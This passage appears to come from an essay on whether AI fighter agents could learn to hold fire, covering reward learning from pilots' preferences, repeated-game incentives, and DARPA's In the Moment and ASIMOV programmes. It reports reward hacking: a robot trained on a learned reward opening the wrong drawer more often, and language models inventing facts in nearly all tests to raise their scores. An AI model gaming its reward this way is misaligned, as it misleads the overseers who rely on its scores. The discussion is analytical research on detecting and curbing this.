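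Several defenders of autonomous weapons think critics ask too much of machines. Sparrow credits the roboticist Ronald Arkin with the view that a machine need only do as well as soldiers actually do in battle. Sparrow sets out two stricter standards, near-perfection and the performance of a soldier who makes every reasonable effort, but does not choose between them. In *Beyond the Ban*, Trabucco and the legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller likewise compare how well machines and human soldiers can comply with the law. In a separate article, Heller (2023) disputes the claim that human compassion is indispensable in war.

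Flight 655 supports the defenders, since people made that mistake. Stigler's decision supports the critics, because the law probably did not require him to spare the bomber, and a machine that complied with it perfectly could have shot the bomber down. Matching human performance would also be difficult to build into self-play, because somebody would first have to find out how often pilots correctly hold fire, and most of those decisions leave no record.

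### Whether ACE tested a decision not to engage

No published ACE test appears to have measured whether an agent would spare an aircraft it could have shot down. The closest is the 2021 simulation that The War Zone described, in which agents had to keep a clear avenue of fire. That rule could make an agent delay a shot, but the target was still an enemy it was supposed to destroy.

The X-62A's dogfights also did not test whether agents could recognise an aircraft that should not be a target. DARPA's *ACE Program Achieves World First for AI in Aerospace* (2024) refers to a foundation for "ethical, trusted, human-machine teaming", but the agents' achievement in those flights was keeping a safe distance from a known opponent. ACE's pilot studies measured people's trust in the agents.

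Officials declined to give Breaking Defense (2024) and other outlets detailed results from the flights, so they may have tested restraint and kept the results secret. But they had little reason to test it, because ACE was always designed on the assumption that a human would choose the target.

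## The view that a reward for restraint can be built from human judgement

Self-play cannot determine how bad a wrongful shot is, but engineers can build a reward from pilots' opinions about it. On this view, pilots watch two recorded engagements and say which one they prefer, and a program works out the reward from many such choices. The pilots don't have to write a rule for holding fire or set a penalty. A related proposal instead changes the game so that an agent that shoots too readily does worse in later encounters as a result.

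### Choosing between two recordings

Christiano and colleagues (2017), in *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences*, showed people pairs of short clips of an agent's behaviour and asked which was better. From about 900 such choices, which took less than an hour, a simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips without anyone having written a reward for them.

*On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (2023) describes the method as four steps, which then repeat:

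1. The agent acts, and the computer stores clips of what it did.
2. A person compares pairs of clips and picks the better one or calls a tie.
3. A program called a reward model learns to score clips so that the scores predict the person's choices.
4. The agent trains by ordinary reinforcement learning, with the model's scores as its reward.

The predictions usually follow the Bradley–Terry formula. If *R*_A and *R*_B are the total scores of two clips,

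P(A preferred to B) = e^(*R*_A) / (e^(*R*_A) + e^(*R*_B)) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(*R*_A − *R*_B)))

Apart from its units, this is the Elo formula with clips in place of players.

Suppose both clips show an agent intercepting an unidentified aircraft. In clip A it flies alongside, sees an airline's markings and turns away. In clip B it fires from 2,500 feet without looking. Early in training, the model gives A a score of 1.5 and B a score of 0.5, so it predicts that a pilot will choose A with a probability of 1 / (1 + e^(−1)), or 73%. If nine out of ten pilots choose A, training widens the gap between the scores to ln 9, or about 2.2, which makes the prediction 90%. The agent then receives about 2.2 more reward for looking first than for firing without looking, a difference that nobody set by hand and that follows from the pilots' choices.

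Comparisons can also show how bad pilots consider a wrongful shot to be. Suppose pilots split evenly over whether to fire at an aircraft that is 90% likely to be hostile. If they weigh the chances consistently, they treat hitting a harmless aircraft as nine times as bad as hitting a hostile one is good, as in the sceptics' threshold example.

The clips would have to leave out what the aircraft turned out to be. Pilots will condemn a shot if they learn that the target was an airliner and approve of it if they learn that it was a bomber, even if the agent had the same information both times. An agent trained on those verdicts would be rewarded partly for luck.

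Adding up a score for each moment of a clip can also misrepresent what people prefer. *SP3O* (2026) relays the criticism that people may prefer one of two clips with equal totals because of how it ends. A pilot might well prefer a clip that ends with the agent turning away from an airliner to one that ends with its nose still pointed at the airliner, since the pilot can imagine what comes next.

### What the method has done in flight

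*Reward Learning with Trees* (2022) argues that experts on fast jets "know good handling when they see it" but can't say directly why it is good. If the same is true of holding fire, comparisons could draw out knowledge that interviews would miss.

The reward model in that work is a tree of simple tests on the recorded flight, with a score at the end of each branch. Engineers can follow the branches to see why a flight scored badly. *Learning Interpretable Models of Aircraft Handling Behaviour* (2023) found that trees with about 20 end points performed nearly as well as neural networks on several handling tasks. But the judges in those experiments were programs. Real pilots would be less consistent, and according to the paper, a realistic version would need several experts who know different things.

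Merk, Geles and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Acrobatic Flight from Preferences*, trained small drones to do acrobatics. Hand-made rewards agreed with human judgement only 60.7% of the time, where chance would give 50%. Agents that learned from comparisons using the paper's method reached 88.4% of the performance achieved with a hand-made reward, compared with 55.2% for a standard preference method. Real drones then flew the manoeuvres without further training.

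These results make it plausible that pilots could teach an agent to fly in a style they approve of by comparing clips of its flying. Restraint may be harder to teach this way, because a judge can spot a clumsy loop in a clip but often can't tell whether an aircraft was a legitimate target.

### When the agent trains hard against the model

A reward model only approximates the people whose choices it learned from, and long training tends to lead an agent into situations where the approximation is poor. *CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studied a case that closely resembles hitting the wrong target. A robot had to open the middle drawer of a cabinet, and a reward model called Robometer scored its attempts from camera images. Robometer was not built from judgements about force, but the way it failed is relevant to a reward for restraint.

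Before this training, the robot opened the right drawer in 17.2% of attempts and the wrong one in 14.1%. The table shows how these rates changed, in percentage points.

| Reward used in training | Right drawer | Wrong drawer |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| The simulator's own record of success | +13.9 | +1.6 |
| Robometer, with corrected images | +14.1 | +1.9 |

Most of the robot's failures achieved very little, and Robometer scored them low. Opening the wrong drawer looked like progress, so it scored well, and training made it more common. Standard checks would have missed this, because the robot's success rate was rising and Robometer scored a success above a random failure 85% of the time. That figure was only 54% when the failure was opening the wrong drawer. On a physical robot, training on Robometer raised the rate of opening the wrong drawer from 8.3% to 24.2%.

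A well-flown attack on an airliner looks much like a well-flown attack on a bomber. A reward model trained mainly on clips of skilful and clumsy flying might rate both highly, and engineers who checked only its overall accuracy and the number of bombers destroyed would not notice the problem.

Luo and colleagues also fixed the problem by scoring each attempt again on images in which every object the instruction didn't name was back in its original place, so opening the wrong drawer earned no reward. A combat simulator could do something similar by scoring each fight as though every harmless aircraft were still flying, since its data show which ones are harmless. That would remove the credit for shooting down an airliner but wouldn't penalize the shot, so designers would still need pilots' judgements to set a penalty.

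Language models trained on learned rewards show how large the problem can become. Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, found that 41% to 66% of the improvement in a model's score did not reflect better quality. When the reward model gave higher scores to confident details, the language models learned to invent facts about things that didn't exist, and did so in 97% to 100% of tests. In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), a model trained on medical questions improved on a separate, more trusted measure until about step 240, when it reached 31.2%. It then got worse on that measure, while the score it was trained on kept rising to 72%.

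These figures come from text, so they don't predict how often a fighter agent would go wrong. The best response to them is to keep collecting human judgements while the agent trains, as Christiano and colleagues did, so that pilots see its new habits before they become fixed. A second panel of pilots could rate the agent without engineers using those ratings to train it, and the engineers could stop training when the ratings began to fall. Wang and colleagues found that frequent checks with mild penalties worked better than rare checks with severe ones when the expected penalty was the same.

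### Fights that affect later fights

Designers might get some restraint without asking anyone to judge it by letting the result of one encounter affect the next. Suppose two air forces send patrols over a disputed sea. The table gives the score for one side in each encounter.

| | Other side holds fire | Other side shoots |
|---|---|---|
| Hold fire | 1 | −3 |
| Shoot | 2 | −1 |

If the patrols meet only once, each does better by shooting, whatever the other does, so both shoot and score −1. If both had held fire, each would have scored 1. This is the prisoner's dilemma. *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games* (2026) explains that in a single encounter, mutual defection (here, both sides shooting) is the only outcome from which neither side can gain by changing its choice alone, and that repeated encounters can change this.

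Now suppose there is a 90% chance of another meeting after each one, and the other side holds fire until it is attacked and then shoots at every later meeting. An air force that always holds fire can expect a total of 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …, or 10. One that always shoots gets 2 at the first meeting and −1 at each later one, for an expected total of −7, so holding fire is far better. If the chance of another meeting is only 20%, the expected totals are 1.25 for holding fire and 1.75 for shooting, so shooting is again the better choice.

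Linked fights could also protect the surrender signal, because opponents that remembered a faked surrender would not accept another from the same side.

The best-known strategy for such games is tit-for-tat, which cooperates at first and then copies the other player's last move. The political scientist Robert Axelrod held a tournament around 1980 in which players scored 3 points each when both cooperated and 1 each when both defected. If only one defected, the defector scored 5 and the other player 0. Tit-for-tat won with an average of 504 points over 200 rounds, when unbroken cooperation would have earned 600.

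People wrote the programs in Axelrod's tournament, however, and agents that have to learn for themselves often do worse. *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games* cites several studies in which learning agents frequently ended up not cooperating. A long repeated game has a huge number of stable outcomes, including one in which everybody attacks, and trial and error is not guaranteed to reach a good one. Designers can make a good outcome more likely. *Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation* (2026) describes an earlier method in which an agent learns a cooperative policy and a hostile one, then switches between them depending on how the other side behaves.

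*Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo et al., 2017) describes an experiment in which agents could choose whether to shoot. Two agents collected apples in a small grid world and earned one point per apple. Each could also fire a beam, and two hits removed the other agent for a fixed time. A hit earned no points, so an agent's only reason to shoot was to have the apples to itself for a while. The experimenters varied how fast the apples grew back and how long a removed agent stayed away. The agents learned to shoot often when apples were scarce and removal lasted a long time, but mostly left each other alone when apples were plentiful.

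The peaceful agents had learned restraint without any reward for it. But the experimenters had set the payoffs and the supply of apples, and they could make the agents aggressive again by slowing the apples' growth. Anyone who uses a repeated game to teach restraint therefore still decides how much of it the agent will learn, though less openly than by setting a penalty.

Leibo and colleagues also found that agents that cared more about distant rewards learned to shoot more quickly, because the benefit of removing a rival comes later. This seems to conflict with *Learning to cooperate in a changing world* (2026), which argues that caring about the future promotes cooperation. Both can be right, because foresight favours holding fire when the other side would survive to retaliate, but shooting when the shot would eliminate it. A destroyed aircraft can't retaliate, so whether foresight favours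 restraint in air combat depends on whether the rest of its air force is part of the game.

Restraint that an agent learns only because it brings more reward is prudence, and it may disappear when the other side is weak. If the other air force in the example never shot back, an agent would earn 2 at each meeting by shooting and 1 by holding fire, or 20 rather than 10 in total. An airliner cannot shoot back, and the crippled bomber that Stigler spared effectively could not either.

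The best reply is that others may retaliate on the victim's behalf. In what game theorists call indirect reciprocity, players treat one another according to their reputations, so a player who harms a helpless one can suffer if third parties hear of it. A state that shoots down an airliner, for example, may face sanctions or lose allies. Designers could put such reactions into the simulation, but an agent trained this way might hold fire only where it expected witnesses. Human judges can mark down a shot at a helpless person even if nobody would avenge the victim.

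### Experts who disagree: In the Moment

Human judges disagree, which makes it difficult to build a reward from their judgements. If half the pilots would fire in a situation and half would not, the Bradley–Terry formula gives both choices the same score. An agent trained on those scores will have no preference between firing and holding fire, which neither group wanted.

DARPA's In the Moment programme deals with decisions of this kind. When DARPA announced it in March 2022, the agency pointed out that two seasoned military leaders may respond differently to the same situation, and that there is often no single right answer. The programme tries to make an algorithm decide as a particular trusted person would, rather than averaging different people's views. Its first phase dealt with battlefield triage, in which a medic has to choose whom to treat first. Turek's *DARPA's In the Moment (ITM)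 Program* defines trust as a person's willingness to delegate difficult decisions to the algorithm.

McVay, de Visser and colleagues, in *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*, describe four attributes on which medics differ: how much weight they give to a patient's moral responsibility for what happened, to whether the patient belongs to their own unit, to their own safety, and to searching for more casualties instead of staying with the present one. Medics first answer test scenarios, and their answers give each of them a profile.

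The software company Kitware built some of the algorithms. According to Kitware's *Ethical, Explainable AI in Action*, a language model rates how strongly each option reflects each attribute, and the algorithm then uses simple arithmetic to pick the option closest to the person's profile. Suppose a medic scores 0.8 for weighing moral responsibility. If treating patient A rates 0.9 on that attribute and treating patient B rates 0.3, the algorithm chooses A.

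*ALIGN* (2025) shows the effect in a case with two injured people, a thief and someone who tried to stop the thief. An ordinary language model treated the thief first, because the thief's injuries were worse. When the researchers set it to give high weight to moral desert, it treated the other person first.

McVay and colleagues tested whether 64 military participants, mostly combat medics, would trust such algorithms. The participants chose the aligned algorithm over an unaligned one in 85% of forced choices. They trusted an algorithm more when its decisions were closer to their own, but the correlation was only about 0.22, so agreement accounted for roughly 5% of the variation in trust.

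The experiment supports the idea that people will delegate to a program that decides as they do, but it doesn't show that the program decides well. An algorithm that copied a medic's preference for the medic's own unit could break the law, because the First Geneva Convention allows only urgent medical reasons to determine the order in which medics treat wounded soldiers. Similarly, a program that copied a trigger-happy pilot would fire too readily.

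In the Moment still offers a useful way to handle disagreement among pilots. An air force could choose a commander whose judgement it trusts, train the agent on that commander's choices and hold the commander responsible for the standard. It could also have the agent hold fire and ask for instructions when pilots disagree.

Kitware says that it and its university partners have produced 60 publications from the programme, and it has released its algorithms as open-source software. The second phase began in April 2025 and extends the work to cybersecurity. It aims for people to prefer the aligned algorithm 85% of the time, up from 60%. Kitware's *Building AI That Humans Can Trust* (January 2026) still gives the programme's two subjects as triage and cybersecurity, neither of which involves a decision to shoot.

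### Measuring ethical difficulty: ASIMOV

DARPA's other relevant programme, ASIMOV, does concern weapons. It aims to measure how ethically difficult a military situation is and how ready an autonomous system is to act in it, but DARPA's *ASIMOV* says the programme will not develop autonomous systems or algorithms for them. In December 2024, DARPA (2024) announced contracts with seven organisations, including Kitware, Lockheed Martin and the University of New South Wales. The programme manager, T. J. Klausutis, said, "We don't know if what we're trying to do is even possible."

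The New Republic reported a budget for ASIMOV of $5 million for 2024 and $22 million for 2025. Keller's *COVAR to explore ethical use of artificial intelligence (AI) and machine autonomy* describes ASIMOV as a 24-month programme, so it should end in December 2026 if the 24 months began when DARPA announced the contracts.

Two papers by contractors probably came out of ASIMOV, though neither names it. A large group from Kitware helped write one of them, *REBAR* (Diller, Barnes and colleagues, 2026), and the company says it won a $3.9 million contract under the programme (Kitware, 2024). REBAR breaks broad principles, such as responsibility and reliability, down into 135 things that a simulator can check. Each test has a difficulty from 0 to 100, and the results show the share of tests the system passed and the difficulty of those it passed.

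Diller and colleagues tried this on a simulated drone that searched for military targets and marked them, in 215 configurations with varying numbers of civilians nearby. A computer measured how the drone's tactical skill compared with its restraint. The drone was good at recognising targets and bystanders, and it usually completed its mission. But it often marked targets close to civilians when it should have held back, even in the easy configurations.

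The scale needs work. A test is rated only as hard as its easiest condition, so in the paper's example of spotting vehicles, a test in thick fog would count as very easy if it took place at noon without rain. A system can also raise its difficulty score by failing an easy check, because only the checks it passed count towards that score. The share of checks passed reveals such failures, so quoting either number without the other could badly mislead a commander.

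Akay, Tolley and Abbass (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Aggregation of Ethical Attributes in Simulated-Command*, studied how to combine competing values into a single score. In their invented example, an autonomous weapon scores 15 for protecting friendly troops and 4 for proportionality in one scenario, and 8 and 10 in another. When the computer set the weights from how much the scores varied, it gave the two values weights of 0.54 and 0.46. The first scenario then scored 9.94 to the second's 8.92, which made it the better place to use the weapon. Adding an expert's estimates changed the weights to 0.07 and 0.93, and the second scenario then scored higher, by 9.86 to 4.77.

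Akay and colleagues conclude that human judgement matters, and it did change the result. But the expert never said how important proportionality was. The method gives a value more weight when the expert's estimate of how its scores will vary differs from the simulation, so it would have given proportionality no weight if the expert had estimated perfectly. Pilots' comparisons would reveal the weights more directly.

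A simulator can calculate a score like REBAR's, so an engineer could train an agent on it and supply the reward that the sceptics say is missing. But the agent could learn to exploit gaps in the benchmark, much as the robot learned to open the wrong drawer. The benchmark would then be a poor test, and the engineer would need a second one that the agent had not trained on.

### Rare cases and calm judges

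Decisions to hold fire are rare in the record, so a reward model would have few real examples to learn from. Even in simulation, if one clip in a thousand shows an airliner, only about two of 900 random comparisons will include one, so engineers would have to create such encounters deliberately. REBAR turns written descriptions into thousands of variations, and a similar tool could produce ambiguous intercepts for pilots to judge. Engineers would again be eliciting the pilots' expertise, but as choices instead of rules or reward terms.

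A single clip may also be too short to show what went wrong. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) tests how language models choose targets over several turns of a simulated war, because earlier research suggests that single decisions don't reveal risks that build up over time. Pilots might approve each of five intercepts in a row without noticing that the agent was provoking the other side.

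Another objection is that pilots judging at a screen are not under fire, and may call a shot reckless that they would have taken in the air. This is partly an advantage, since fear distorts judgement, as it seems to have done aboard the Vincennes. There is also a little evidence that answers given in calm conditions match later behaviour. McVay and colleagues report that medics' answers to the written scenarios predicted what they did in a more realistic virtual-reality emergency, including the order in which they treated patients and how they responded to a threat. However, their slides don't include the strength of the effects, and the medics were not in real danger.

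A calm judge can also be too willing to wait, because somebody else bears the risk of waiting. It would help to choose judges who have flown real intercepts and to ask them to compare whole sets of results. For instance, a pilot could choose between two agents based on their results over a hundred intercepts, where one spares every airliner but loses two friendly crews and the other loses no crews but shoots down an airliner.
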